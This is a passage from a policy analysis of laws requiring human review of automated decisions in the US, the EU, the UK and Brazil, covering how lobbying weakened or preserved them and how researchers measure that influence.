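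The proposal most dangerous to human-decision requirements was a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state laws that regulated AI. The House of Representatives passed it on 22 May 2025 as part of a large budget bill, by 215 votes to 214. The moratorium expressly covered "automated decision systems", defined to include software whose scores or recommendations materially influence a human decision, so it would have applied to Colorado's law, California's privacy regulations and, once passed, SB 947.

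The moratorium exempted general laws that treated AI the same as comparable systems. Ordinary discrimination law would have remained in force, but a rule requiring human review only because software was involved probably would not. A state could have stayed within the exemption by requiring a hearing before every dismissal, whether or not software was involved, but employers would have opposed that rule more strongly.

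Senators tried to save the moratorium by linking it to federal broadband money, and some negotiated over a shorter, five-year version. When that compromise collapsed, the Senate voted 99–1 on 1 July to remove the moratorium. Opposition was weaker than the margin suggests, since even Sen. Ted Cruz, the moratorium's leading advocate in the Senate, voted for removal once it was clear he had lost. An attempt to attach pre-emption to the annual defence bill also failed late that year.

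Trump then acted without Congress. In an order of 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, he told the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones and attach conditions to some broadband funding. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so a human-decision requirement remains valid unless a court blocks it, Congress overrides it or the state repeals or amends it.

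The order's main complaints concerned laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs or force companies to disclose information. Human review requires neither. A reviewer can renew a tenant's lease without changing her risk score. Colorado's notices and explanations are more vulnerable to a legal challenge, because a company could argue that they compel it to speak. If a court struck them down, the right to review might remain in law, but fewer people would know to use it.

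The White House's legislative recommendations of March 2026 could affect human review requirements more directly. The White House asked Congress to override state AI laws that impose undue burdens. One principle was that states should not unduly burden the use of AI for something that would be lawful without it. Dismissing an at-will employee without a hearing is lawful, so an employer could argue that requiring a hearing only when AI is involved is an undue burden. A state would reply that a brief review is not an undue burden. The recommendations would preserve general consumer protection laws and states' rules on their own use of AI, which might protect reviews of decisions by public agencies. The recommendations have no legal force unless Congress acts on them.

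By autumn 2026, the debate in Congress had moved towards the safety of the most powerful AI models. On 16 October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had been circulating in Congress. The bill covered outside evaluation of these models and the government's power to block dangerous ones, but it would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and said it would be rewritten, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

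If the final wording overrides only state laws on the safety of advanced models, it will not affect human-decision requirements. Those requirements cover systems such as a landlord's scoring program, and a tenant's request for a review is unrelated to whether a model is safe to release. But a clause covering all state regulation of AI could cancel SB 26-189 and SB 947 as a side effect.

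## The right against solely automated decisions in the European Union, the United Kingdom and Brazil

In 1978, when hardly any firm could have automated a loan refusal, France passed a data protection law that barred public bodies and companies from judging someone's conduct based solely on a computerised personality profile. The EU adopted a similar rule in its 1995 data protection directive and again in Article 22 of the GDPR. Long before software could make such decisions, then, some European legislators expected a person to make them. Evidence that the norm is this old is harder to find in American law.

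In Europe, businesses that want more freedom to automate decisions are therefore the challengers. Their attempt to weaken the existing right in the European Union has so far failed. The United Kingdom relaxed its restrictions but kept human review on request. Brazil removed the requirement that a human conduct the review before its law took effect.

### What Article 22 forbids

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The preamble's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without human intervention. A shop's software can still choose which shoes to advertise to a customer, because that choice rarely affects the customer significantly.

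A firm may still leave a decision to software if this is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Germany has used the second exception to let an insurer's software approve a customer's claim without human involvement. The software may refuse a claim by itself only when it applies binding fee rules for medical treatment, and the customer can then ask for a person to intervene.

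A firm that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. If the software uses sensitive data, such as health records, the firm needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. Article 22 therefore bans solely automated decisions and gives people a right to review on request when an exception lifts the ban.

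Much depends on the word "necessary". The EU's data protection regulators said in guidelines adopted in 2018 that automation is not necessary if the firm has another effective and less intrusive way to reach the same goal. But they accepted that high volume can make human decisions impractical. In their example, a popular employer receives tens of thousands of applications for one job and may use software to remove the irrelevant ones. CalChamber's staffing agency, with its thousands of résumés, might have made the same argument in Europe.

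Under the guidelines, human involvement counts only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this idea to drivers whom Uber had cut off for alleged fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found their involvement little more than symbolic. SB 947 does not give most app drivers in California this protection.

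### The SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 was less clear about decisions that two organisations make between them. In Germany, a bank refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score for her from SCHUFA, the country's main credit agency. When she asked how it had calculated the score, SCHUFA gave her a general outline but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that it made no decisions, since the bank had decided whether to lend.

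If SCHUFA was right, Article 22 might not have protected the applicant from either company. The bank could say that an employee had handled the application, and SCHUFA could say that the bank had made the decision. The bank also could not explain SCHUFA's calculation, because it had never seen it.

The EU Court of Justice closed this gap on 7 December 2023. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The Court of Justice reasoned that a narrower reading would let companies avoid Article 22 by having one company produce the score and another make the decision. It also read the article as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it, which matters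 because many people never learn that software has scored them.

The judgment moves the test for when the right applies from sole reliance on a score towards heavy reliance on it, at least for scores that one company sells to another. If a loan officer reads the whole application but nearly always follows the score, California's privacy rules do not cover her decision, but in Europe the agency that supplied the score may need to qualify for one of the three exceptions.

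This reasoning applies less clearly to a score that a firm produces for itself. A warehouse that scores its own workers' productivity also decides whom to dismiss, so responsibility is not divided between two firms, as it was in the case that worried the court. A judge could still hold that the score determines the outcome if managers almost always follow it. The reasoning is also hard to apply in practice because SCHUFA's duties depend on how its customers use its scores. SCHUFA may send the same low score to two banks, and one may treat it as final while the other considers it alongside many other facts.

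In February 2025 the same court strengthened the right to an explanation in a case where a mobile phone company had rejected an Austrian customer after an automated credit check. It held that people can demand an intelligible account of how the system used their data, and that a complicated formula is not enough. Trade secrets may limit what they see, but a regulator or court must weigh secrecy against their right to an explanation. An explanation can help an applicant point a human reviewer to a specific error, such as a wrong address in the credit agency's records.

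### The Digital Omnibus proposal

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU data law that it presented as simplification. Draghi and others were then blaming regulation for Europe's weak technology sector. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) reproduces the Commission's wording for Article 22, which would let a firm use software alone when the decision was necessary for a contract, "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise". Under the accompanying explanation, a firm with several equally effective automated methods should choose the least intrusive.

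The Commission gave legal certainty as its reason, and this has some merit. People could make almost any decision if a firm hired enough of them, so under a very strict reading of "necessary" the contract exception would almost never apply. The regulators' example of the popular employer avoids that result, but a bank with 300 applications a day cannot tell from it whether it receives enough to qualify for the exception.

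The Commission's proposal went much further than the problem required. Under the current rule, a bank with a few hundred applications has to explain why its staff could not decide them. The proposal would have stopped the availability of staff from counting against the bank. The bank might have argued that it needed a decision on each application to lend, and that software was its way of reaching one. The Commission could instead have listed circumstances that make automation necessary, such as very large volumes or a customer's need for an answer within seconds.

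The Commission also replaced "the right not to be subject to" an automated decision with a statement that such decisions "may" happen "only where" an exception applies. Critics disliked the change of tone, but its legal effect would probably have been small, since "only where" still forbids automated decisions outside the exceptions and the Court of Justice already treated the article as a prohibition.

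The Commission's proposal would have kept human review on request, because it did not change the paragraph that contains it. But that paragraph refers to exceptions listed in paragraph 2, which the proposal merged into paragraph 1. The outdated reference is an odd mistake in a proposal intended to make the law clearer, but a court would surely have worked out what legislators meant.

So the change would have shifted the burden of acting first from the bank to the applicant, as AK Europa and EDRi feared. At present a bank must justify automating its refusals before it starts. Under the change, it could have automated them routinely and provided a reviewer for applicants who objected. If most rejected applicants never objected, as with most patients refused treatment under Medicare Advantage, a person would have seen only a small share of the refusals.

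Another part of the package could have made it harder for workers to discover what software had done. The Commission wanted firms to be able to refuse a request for personal data, or charge for it, if someone abused the right "for purposes other than the protection of their data". An employer might have called it abuse if a dismissed driver requested his records to sue. The February compromise instead requires the firm to demonstrate an "abusive intention", such as making a request in order to be paid for withdrawing it. In *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, Turki (2026) reports on a European Trade Union Institute study that concluded that the Commission's proposal weakened the data rights of all workers in the EU. Turki also notes that the Commission had not carried out a full impact assessment, and that Uber drivers had used requests for their data to defend their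 rights.

### Business support and the February deletion

Business groups supported the package and complained when governments began to cut it back. The Confederation of Swedish Enterprise (Svenskt Näringsliv) called the change a step "in completely the wrong direction" in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*. In a joint statement of 24 June, published by FEDMA as *Keep the Digital Omnibus true to its promise* (2026), industry groups told governments that "negotiation speed must not come at the expense of EU competitiveness". FEDMA represents the data and marketing industry, which has a large stake in the rules on cookies. Because the package also covered AI training, the definition of personal data and the reporting of security breaches, a group's support for it is weak evidence that the group cared about Article 22 in particular.

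The same caution applies to critics of the lobbying. LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EUs roll back of digital rights* argues that large technology companies influenced the package, with the definition of personal data as one of its main examples. A narrower definition could have let Meta and Google treat some online tracking as outside the GDPR. A bank or an insurer would gain more from the change to Article 22 than a company that sells advertising would.

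The first compromise text in the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, removed the Commission's changes to Article 22 and its new definition of personal data. Cyprus, which drafted the compromises as holder of the presidency, circulated the text on 20 February 2026, as IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* reports. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed the deletions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* described Article 22 as one of the GDPR's key safeguards and credited policymakers with listening to civil society, academics and data protection authorities. The EU's data protection authorities had delivered their formal opinion on the package ten days before Cyprus circulated its text.

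Member states then commented on the text line by line. In the Council of the EU's *Consultation on Omnibus VII (GDPR/P2B/ePrivacy) Digital rules* (2026), Germany asked for a narrower GDPR that would exempt small firms and low-risk processing where possible. It wanted to restore part of the Commission's definition of personal data and preferred the Commission's 96-hour deadline for reporting breaches to the 72 hours in the compromise. It did not comment on the first two paragraphs of Article 22. Because Germany defended the Commission's proposals on other points, its silence here suggests that it could accept the existing rule.

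Denmark was more open about its disappointment. In June comments included in the Council of the EU's *Comments on the Presidency revised compromise text* (2026), it wrote that none of the changes to the Commission's proposal was a red line by itself, but that together they meant "not much simplification left". Its first example was AI, where governments had cut back proposals on sensitive data and on training. Since Denmark treated no single change as a red line, it was unlikely to defend the provision on automated decisions.

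These comments also show an advantage of defending the existing law. Once the presidency had deleted the proposed change to Article 22, the article would stay as it was unless a government asked for the change back and persuaded others. Governments that were content with the deletion, or busy with the rules on cookies, could leave their rows blank.

### From the June postponement to the October mandate

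In June 2026 the groups that wanted to change the law asked for a delay, which Bloomfield treats as a tactic for defenders of the status quo. The presidency had hoped to settle the Council's position by the end of the month, but it took the item off the agenda after Germany and seven other states, including Italy, Poland and Sweden, requested more time. AAVIT, a Czech trade association, welcomed the postponement in *Digital Omnibus* on behalf of more than 30 associations that had signed a joint appeal.

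The associations had a good reason to wait. The law and economics blog Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) complained that what remained of the GDPR reforms had mostly moved into explanatory passages and regulators' guidance, which don't bind companies or courts as a law's articles do. An early agreement would have locked that outcome into the Council's position. Waiting kept open the chance of a better text, though it meant living longer with the law they disliked. One therefore can't tell which side a group is on from its support for delay without also knowing what it expects to happen next.

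The postponement achieved little for them. Ireland took over the presidency in July. Ambassadors declined to adopt its compromise on 7 October but agreed a text on 21 October, after the presidency strengthened protection for trade secrets, according to Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany had wanted the likely effects assessed first and also disagreed with the rules on cookies.

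Automated decisions are not among the headline points of the 179-page agreement, which are cookies, AI training, pseudonymised data and trade secrets. White notes in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council kept the GDPR's existing definition of personal data, another of the February decisions. The deletion of the Article 22 change probably survived too.

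The European Parliament has not yet agreed its position. In June its civil liberties and industry committees produced a joint draft that largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier civil liberties draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Members then tabled more than 1,000 amendments. In its *Ranking*, the campaign group noyb judged that 248 amendments from the centre-right EPP, the Parliament's largest group, would weaken privacy, as Rijo reports. Parliament expects to agree its position in February 2027 and cannot start negotiating with the Council until it does.

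Supporters of the Commission's wording could still revive it in those talks, but they would need a majority in Parliament and the agreement of the governments that removed it nearly a year earlier. If the talks fail, Article 22 stays as it is.

### The delay to the AI Act's oversight duties

A separate part of the Omnibus has already delayed the AI Act's rules on human oversight. The Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including many that employers use to hire, promote or dismiss people and that lenders use to assess credit. These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but for most of these systems they now begin on 2 December 2027. High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as machinery, has until August 2028. Parliament approved the amending law on 16 June (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules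 on artificial intelligence*, 2026), and it has been in force since July (Cornelißen, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026).

The delay does not change Article 22, but it affects decisions that Article 22 may not cover. The AI Act applies to systems that advise people as well as to systems that decide alone. Developers must design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias and override the output. Employers and lenders must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties should help people such as a manager who reads the file and then trusts the score, but they will not apply until the end of 2027.

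The EU AI Act's duties on human oversight and explanation would not give a dismissed worker a right to have someone reconsider her case. The Act requires somebody to oversee the system, which could mean watching for faults across thousands of decisions. It also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions, but an employer could meet both duties without hearing the worker's side.

The EU has been stricter about work arranged through apps. Under a 2024 directive on platform work, only a human may decide to suspend or close a worker's account or end their contract, and the worker can ask the platform to review the decision. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, so they were supposed to be introducing a much firmer rule for couriers and drivers while the Commission was proposing to relax the general one.

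### The United Kingdom: from removal to permission with safeguards

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR as domestic law when it left the EU, so its government could rewrite Article 22 without other countries' agreement. In 2021 a task force of Conservative MPs on regulatory reform recommended deleting the article. It argued that having to keep a manual process beside the automated one made AI costly and impractical for routine work, an argument CalChamber later made in California. In September 2021 the government consulted on the idea in *Data: a new direction*. Without Article 22, firms would still have needed a lawful reason to use personal data and would still have had to use it fairly, but people would have lost their specific right to have a human involved in decisions.

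The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, opposed the deletion. It argued that removing human review would not be in people's interests and would probably reduce trust in AI, and it asked the government to consider extending the right to partly automated decisions. In its June 2022 response, the government acknowledged that the vast majority of those who answered the question opposed the deletion, many because they considered human review a key safeguard. The government dropped the plan and promised to clarify the article instead.

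The clarification took three more years. A Conservative bill lapsed when Parliament dissolved for the 2024 election, and the new Labour government put very similar provisions into what became the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The Act received royal assent on 19 June 2025, and its rules on automated decisions took effect on 5 February 2026.

The Act replaces Article 22 with four new articles. A firm may now take most significant decisions by software alone, on any legal ground for using personal data except a new list of "recognised legitimate interests". It no longer has to show that automation is necessary for a contract. The old restrictions continue only for decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin.

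In return, the firm must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement", which writes the regulators' objection to rubber-stamping into the statute. A firm must consider how far profiling produced the decision when judging whether human involvement was meaningful.

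In the example of a hundred dismissals, the new UK rule would treat the five with no human involvement, and probably most of the forty in which a manager only glanced at the score, as automated. The employer could make these dismissals without first showing that it needed to use software, but each worker could then insist that a person consider the case. Workers who did not ask for this would be less protected than under California's SB 947, which requires a check before the dismissal, but those who asked might be better protected because SB 947 does not require the reviewer to listen to them.

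Ministers can change this balance without a new Act. If both Houses of Parliament approve, they can make regulations that specify when human involvement is meaningful and which effects on people are significant enough to count. A minister could use this power to establish that a five-second glance is not meaningful involvement, or to declare that a certain kind of brief check is enough. The second choice would mean that the safeguards applied to fewer decisions, even though their wording stayed the same.

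For now, the details come from the regulator's guidance. In its guidance on AI, the ICO had already told organisations that reviewers must play an active and more than token role. Reviewers should weigh the recommendation, consider other relevant factors and have the authority and competence to reject it. In June 2025 the ICO promised new guidance on automated decisions and a statutory code of practice on AI. The code would carry more weight than ordinary guidance because courts and the regulator must take it into account where relevant.

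In December 2025 the European Commission renewed its decision that British law protects personal data well enough for data to flow freely from the EU to the UK. The Commission had proposed its own looser version of Article 22 a month earlier, which weakened any objection it could make to the British version.

### Brazil: a review without a reviewer

Brazil passed its general data protection law (LGPD) in August 2018. Article 20 gave people the right to ask for "review by a natural person" of decisions based solely on automated processing that affected their interests, including decisions about their credit or professional profile. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it did not restrict the use of automated decisions. A bank could let software refuse any loan, as long as an employee reviewed the refusal if the applicant asked.

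In December 2018, in the last days of his presidency, Michel Temer removed the words "by a natural person", which had been in the law for four months. He used a provisional measure, a presidential decree that takes effect at once but lapses unless Congress turns it into law. The right to a review remained, but the text no longer specified who or what would carry it out.

Congress tried to restore the human reviewer in 2019 when it converted the measure into law. It added a paragraph requiring a natural person to conduct the review. The new data protection authority would write the rules for this requirement, taking into account an organisation's nature and size or the volume of its data processing. President Jair Bolsonaro signed the law on 8 July 2019 but vetoed this paragraph.

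His veto message gave reasons similar to those of American business groups. He argued that making every solely automated decision open to human review would make many companies' current business plans unworkable, especially those of start-ups, and would impair credit risk analysis and financial institutions' new business models. He predicted that this would affect the amount and price of credit, and through them inflation and monetary policy.

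The message contained no estimate of how many people would ask for a review or what one would cost, and a reconsidered loan could affect the inflation rate only very indirectly. It also did not account for the concessions Congress had already made. A review would have happened only on request, and the authority could have set lighter rules for a start-up with ten employees than for a large bank. The president could have left any concerns about cost to the authority.

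The argument for the veto is stronger for very small, frequent decisions. A lender that offers loans of a few dollars by phone might spend more on one review than it earns from the customer, and might respond by lending less to people with thin credit histories. But this supports exempting small loans, whereas the veto also removed the human reviewer for people who lost a job or a mortgage.

Congress can override a veto with an absolute majority in each chamber, but it did not override this one. The LGPD took effect in September 2020 without the vetoed words, so no company ever had to provide a human reviewer under Article 20. Companies must still explain the criteria behind an automated decision on request, except where this would reveal trade secrets. If a company withholds the explanation on those grounds, the authority may audit the system for discrimination.

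Under the remaining right, a rejected applicant can ask for a review, and the bank may respond by running the application through software again. This could help if the applicant has corrected a wrong income figure. It is much less likely to help someone whose explanation doesn't fit any field in the program, like the driver at the locked gate. Brazilian credit law had given borrowers a similar right to a review since 2011, without saying that a person must conduct it.

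Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, revived the idea in a 2023 bill to regulate AI. The bill would have let people request human intervention or review when an AI system's decision significantly affected them. If the organisation could prove that human review was impossible, it would have had to provide an effective alternative. The version that the Senate approved on 10 December 2024 gives people affected by high-risk systems a right to human review, "taking into account the context, the risk and the state of the art". The bill then went to the Chamber of Deputies, which can change it.

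This wording is more cautious than the 2018 law's. It applies only to high-risk systems, so a loan applicant's rights would depend on whether the final list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring, as Pacheco's original did. A company might also cite "the state of the art" to argue that software now reviews decisions better than people do. However, some of the bill's other rights cover recommendations and predictions as well as final decisions, and human review is not limited to decisions that software makes alone. The bill could therefore cover some cases that Article 20 never has.

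### One loan application in three countries

The table shows what a loan applicant could expect if a bank's software rejected the application without using sensitive data and no employee looked at it.

| | EU law now | Commission's 2025 proposal | UK law since February 2026 | Brazilian law now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the bank need a special justification for leaving the decision to software? | Yes: necessity for a contract, a law that authorises it, or explicit consent | Yes, but the bank could rely on a contract even if a person could have decided | No | No |
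| Can the applicant demand a human review? | Yes, where the bank relies on a contract or consent | Same as now | Yes | No, only a review |
| Who could change the rule next? | Parliament and the Council together | – | Ministers, with Parliament's approval, on details such as "meaningful" | Congress, through the AI bill |

Applicants who ask for human review would fare about equally well in Frankfurt and Leeds. The German regulator can also protect applicants who never complain, because it can stop a bank from automating refusals if the bank has no good reason to automate them. The British regulator has to accept the automation and check that the bank offers the safeguards. An applicant in São Paulo could demand a review of the decision, but could not insist that a human do it.

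The three rules were at different stages when opponents tried to change them. Brazil's had not taken effect, so companies had no reviewers in place and nobody had yet used the right. Temer could remove it by decree, and after Bolsonaro's veto its supporters needed a majority to restore it. In Britain, Article 22 and its predecessor had applied for about two decades when ministers proposed to delete it, and many respondents to the consultation could describe what they would lose. But few institutions can block a British government with a majority, and it eventually obtained most of the freedom to automate that the task force had wanted. The Commission needed the consent of both member governments and the European Parliament, and its proposed change to Article 22 was dropped at the first compromise.

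Bloomfield's theory would predict this order, although three cases can't confirm it. The cases differed in politics as well as procedure. Bolsonaro was generally hostile to regulation, while the British government was looking for benefits from leaving the EU. The British outcome fits the theory only partly, because the government abandoned deletion after a consultation it was free to ignore, before any vote in Parliament.

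## What the changes in wording have in common and how far lobbying explains them

Most of the drafting changes in California, Colorado and the European Union kept the principle that a person should decide but reduced the number of cases it affects. Brazil is the main exception, because two presidents there removed the requirement for a human reviewer.

The changes fall into six kinds. A higher trigger applies the duty only when software carries more weight in the decision. A qualifier such as "commercially reasonable" lets an organisation refuse a review it would otherwise owe. Exemptions remove whole groups of people or organisations from the rules, and weaker enforcement makes a breach cheaper or less likely to be detected. Delay lets organisations operate without the duty for longer. Fewer notice requirements mean that fewer people learn that software played a part in decisions about them.

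| Change | Law | Who asked for it | Who adopted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher trigger: "substantially facilitate" became "substantially replace" | California privacy regulations | Business commenters; Newsom urged restraint | The privacy agency's board |
| Higher trigger: "assisted" became "primarily relies" | SB 947 | CalChamber's coalition | California legislature |
| Qualifier: review "to the extent commercially reasonable" | Colorado's SB 26-189 | Companies and educational institutions complained of unlimited appeals; who wrote the phrase is unknown | Colorado legislature, following a working group |
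| Exemption: contractors lost their coverage | SB 947 | CalChamber, Uber and Lyft | California legislature |
| Weaker enforcement: workers cannot sue | SB 947 | CalChamber's coalition complained of litigation | California legislature |
| Delay: duties of human oversight start in December 2027 | EU AI Act | The European Commission | European Parliament and Council |
| Fewer notices: none before an employer uses a system | SB 947 | CalChamber, then Newsom in his veto of SB 7 | McNerney, then the legislature |

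SB 947 also contains a short delay. Successive versions of the bill show that legislators added the start date of 1 July 2027 only in August. Without it, the law would normally have taken effect on 1 January.

Several cuts that look modest can together remove most of a rule's protection. Suppose a rule originally gives 100 dismissed workers a usable claim to a human decision. A higher trigger removes 30% of them, and an exemption removes 30% of the remainder. Dropping a notice requirement leaves 30% of those still covered unaware of their rights, and weaker enforcement means that officials ignore 30% of the rest. Only 24 workers still have a usable claim. The true number would depend on how far the cuts overlap, but a group may gain more from four small concessions than from a single large one.

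Some changes made the rules stricter, so counting only the cuts would overstate how often business gets its way. Colorado's rewrite set a standard for reviewers that the old law lacked, SB 947 gained a clause that shifts the burden of proof to employers, and California's privacy agency dropped an exception for security and fraud prevention.

### One dismissal under five rules

Suppose warehouse software flags a worker for dismissal because her pace has dropped. Her supervisor opens the alert, looks at nothing else and approves the dismissal a minute later. Assume that all five rules are in force, the software used no sensitive data and the employer is large enough for California's privacy act to cover it.

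Article 22 of the GDPR applies, because a reviewer who considers none of the other relevant data gives only token approval. The employer therefore needs one of the three exceptions. It can hardly claim that automation was necessary for the employment contract when the supervisor could have spent half an hour on the case, and consent from someone who fears for her job means little. Unless a national law authorises the decision, the dismissal breaches the GDPR. The worker can go to court, and the data protection authority can act even if she doesn't. In 2024 Italy's authority fined a subsidiary of the delivery company Glovo €5 million under Article 22, according to Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back of digital rights* (2026). The company had used ratings to assign orders and cut off couriers automatically.

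In the United Kingdom the same minute would probably fail the test of "meaningful human involvement", so the dismissal would count as automated. But the employer needs no special reason to automate it. It has to tell the worker about the decision, let her respond and contest it, and have a person reconsider it if she asks. The Information Commissioner's Office enforces these duties, and she can also go to court.

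California's privacy regulations apply to the case for a similar reason. Under them, human involvement requires someone to analyse relevant information besides the software's output, and the supervisor analysed none. The employer therefore had to give notice before using the system and offer either an opt-out or an appeal. If it chose the appeal, the reviewer must consider whatever information the worker submits, as the Business Software Alliance notes in its letter on SB 947. The privacy agency and the Attorney General can enforce the regulations, but the worker cannot sue under them.

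The employer broke SB 947 whether it relied on the software solely or only primarily, a point lawyers could argue over. The law forbids sole reliance and requires a person to corroborate the decision when reliance is primary. The supervisor could have complied by checking the log behind the pace score, without asking the worker why she had slowed down. The signed text also requires a separate written notice, in plain language, stating that a human reviewed the decision and corroborated the software's output, a statement that would be false here. The Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor could bring a case, with a civil penalty of $500 for each violation.

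Colorado's law covers the dismissal because the alert plainly affected the outcome, but it does not forbid a one-minute approval. The employer can satisfy the first duty with a public notice. According to Mondaq's *Colorado Replaces Landmark AI Act*, it then has 30 days to send the worker an explanation, and she can correct her data and request a human review where commercially reasonable. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, according to Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology*, and until 2030 he must usually give the employer 60 days to fix a violation first.

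In a second version of the case, only the supervisor's review is different. He is trained, has full authority and spends ten minutes on the worker's evaluations and attendance record, but then follows the alert because he trusts it more than his own judgement. California's privacy rules on automated decisions no longer apply. The British rule probably doesn't either, nor does Article 22, unless a court extends the SCHUFA judgment to scores that a firm produces for itself. The employer has probably done what SB 947 requires. Colorado's law did little to prevent the first dismissal, but it is now the only one of the five that offers the worker a further review, because it applies whenever the software influenced the result.

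### Three ways to look for influence

If lobbying caused a change in a law's wording, the law would have read differently without the lobbying. Researchers cannot observe that other version, so they have to rely on indirect evidence.

Process tracing reconstructs the sequence of events and checks it against what each explanation predicts. Some checks can only rule an explanation out. For example, a letter sent in May can't have caused an amendment made in April. Other evidence would nearly prove that lobbying changed the wording, such as an email in which a legislator's aide pastes a trade association's sentence into a draft and adds that the association will drop its opposition in return. Such emails rarely become public. People negotiate by phone and in closed meetings, and those who describe the negotiations afterwards have reasons to slant their accounts, because lobbyists want credit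 and legislators prefer to have acted on principle.

Preference attainment compares what a group asked for with what it got. The method takes little effort and works for many groups at once, but it can overstate influence, because a group that asks for what legislators already intended to do will score perfectly without having influenced anyone. It can also understate influence when a group opens with extreme demands and moves the text a long way but still falls far short of them.

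The score also depends on when the researcher starts counting. In its letter of 25 August 2026, the Business Software Alliance asked for a narrower definition of automated decision systems and a clear threshold for when a system materially affects a decision, but it got neither. In the same letter, the alliance thanked McNerney for removing the right to sue and limiting several duties to discipline and dismissal, so a count that began in June would give it a much higher score. The alliance also conceded that the bill's definition matched existing California law, which gave legislators a reason to keep the definition regardless of who objected.

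Text matching uses software to find wording that lobbying letters and laws share. If the same long and unusual sentence appears in both, one probably copied the other, or both copied a third document. "Commercially reasonable" is a short phrase that American commercial law has used for decades, so finding it in a company's letter would prove little. Deletions leave no text to match. Small edits can matter a great deal but barely change a similarity score, as with the change from "or" to "and" in SB 947's clause on workers who exercise their legal rights.

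Comparing the texts side by side avoids some of these errors but not all. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl say the Commission's proposed limit on requests for personal data came from large technology companies, and they quote a Google paper from August 2025. Google wanted firms to be able to refuse a request that would take "a disproportionate effort". The Commission instead proposed letting firms refuse requests from people who abused the right of access. Both proposals would change the same sentence of the GDPR and help firms, but they are different rules. The two organisations also acknowledge that the German government had lobbied for the change.

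Researchers often combine methods for this reason. In a thesis on the EU's media freedom law, Ghodsy (2025) used preference attainment, process tracing and reputational analysis, which identifies the groups insiders regard as influential. If all three methods point to the same group, the case that it had influence is stronger, although its reputation may rest on the same coincidences that inflate its preference attainment score.

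### What research on AI rules has found

One worry about AI regulation is "information capture", in which companies gain control of a decision by overwhelming officials with technical material that only the companies understand. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of it in 2,664 comments on 40 American federal proposals and requests for information. They used language models to extract every source the commenters cited. At equal length, comments from universities, public bodies, civil society groups and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as comments from companies. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the companies' rate.

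Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone give little support for information capture. Companies may still have captured regulators in other ways, since the study didn't cover private meetings or campaign money, or measure whether any comment changed a rule. Their conclusion does fit the letters against the California bills, which made many predictions about cost and innovation but offered few figures.

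Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual companies. Tran and colleagues suggest a division of labour in which associations argue the law on their members' behalf. Similarly, associations did most of the writing about SB 947. This makes preference attainment harder to measure, because an association's letter may reflect the wishes of its most determined members rather than those of the majority.

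Studies of American regulation in general disagree about how much comments matter. Tran and colleagues summarise research by Susan Webb Yackee and others which found that businesses have a disproportionate influence on final rules. They also report a 2026 study of 854 federal rules by Alexander Love, which found that agencies left the binding text unchanged in about two thirds of the cases where they cited a comment. Love argues that agencies acknowledge comments partly to protect themselves in court. An agency's long and respectful reply to a trade association is therefore poor evidence that the association influenced the rule.

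The most useful figures for judging the changes in California come from environmental law. In *Who Gets Heeded?*, Fan and Yao (2026) broke rules from the US Environmental Protection Agency into 12,243 separate obligations, such as a deadline or a reporting duty, and used a language model to match public comments to each obligation. The agency revised 69% of the obligations that five or more commenters addressed, and 51.5% of the others. Among obligations in the same rulemaking, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance. Whether commenters supported or opposed an obligation made no clear difference to whether the agency revised it.

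About half of the obligations that attracted little or no comment changed anyway, though many of the revisions were only editorial. If that is typical, a trade association that objects to ten clauses can expect several to change regardless of its lobbying. Fan and Yao also checked their software against human readers and found that text similarity could not reliably separate editorial changes from substantive ones. This is a serious weakness in using automatic comparisons of drafts to measure lobbying.

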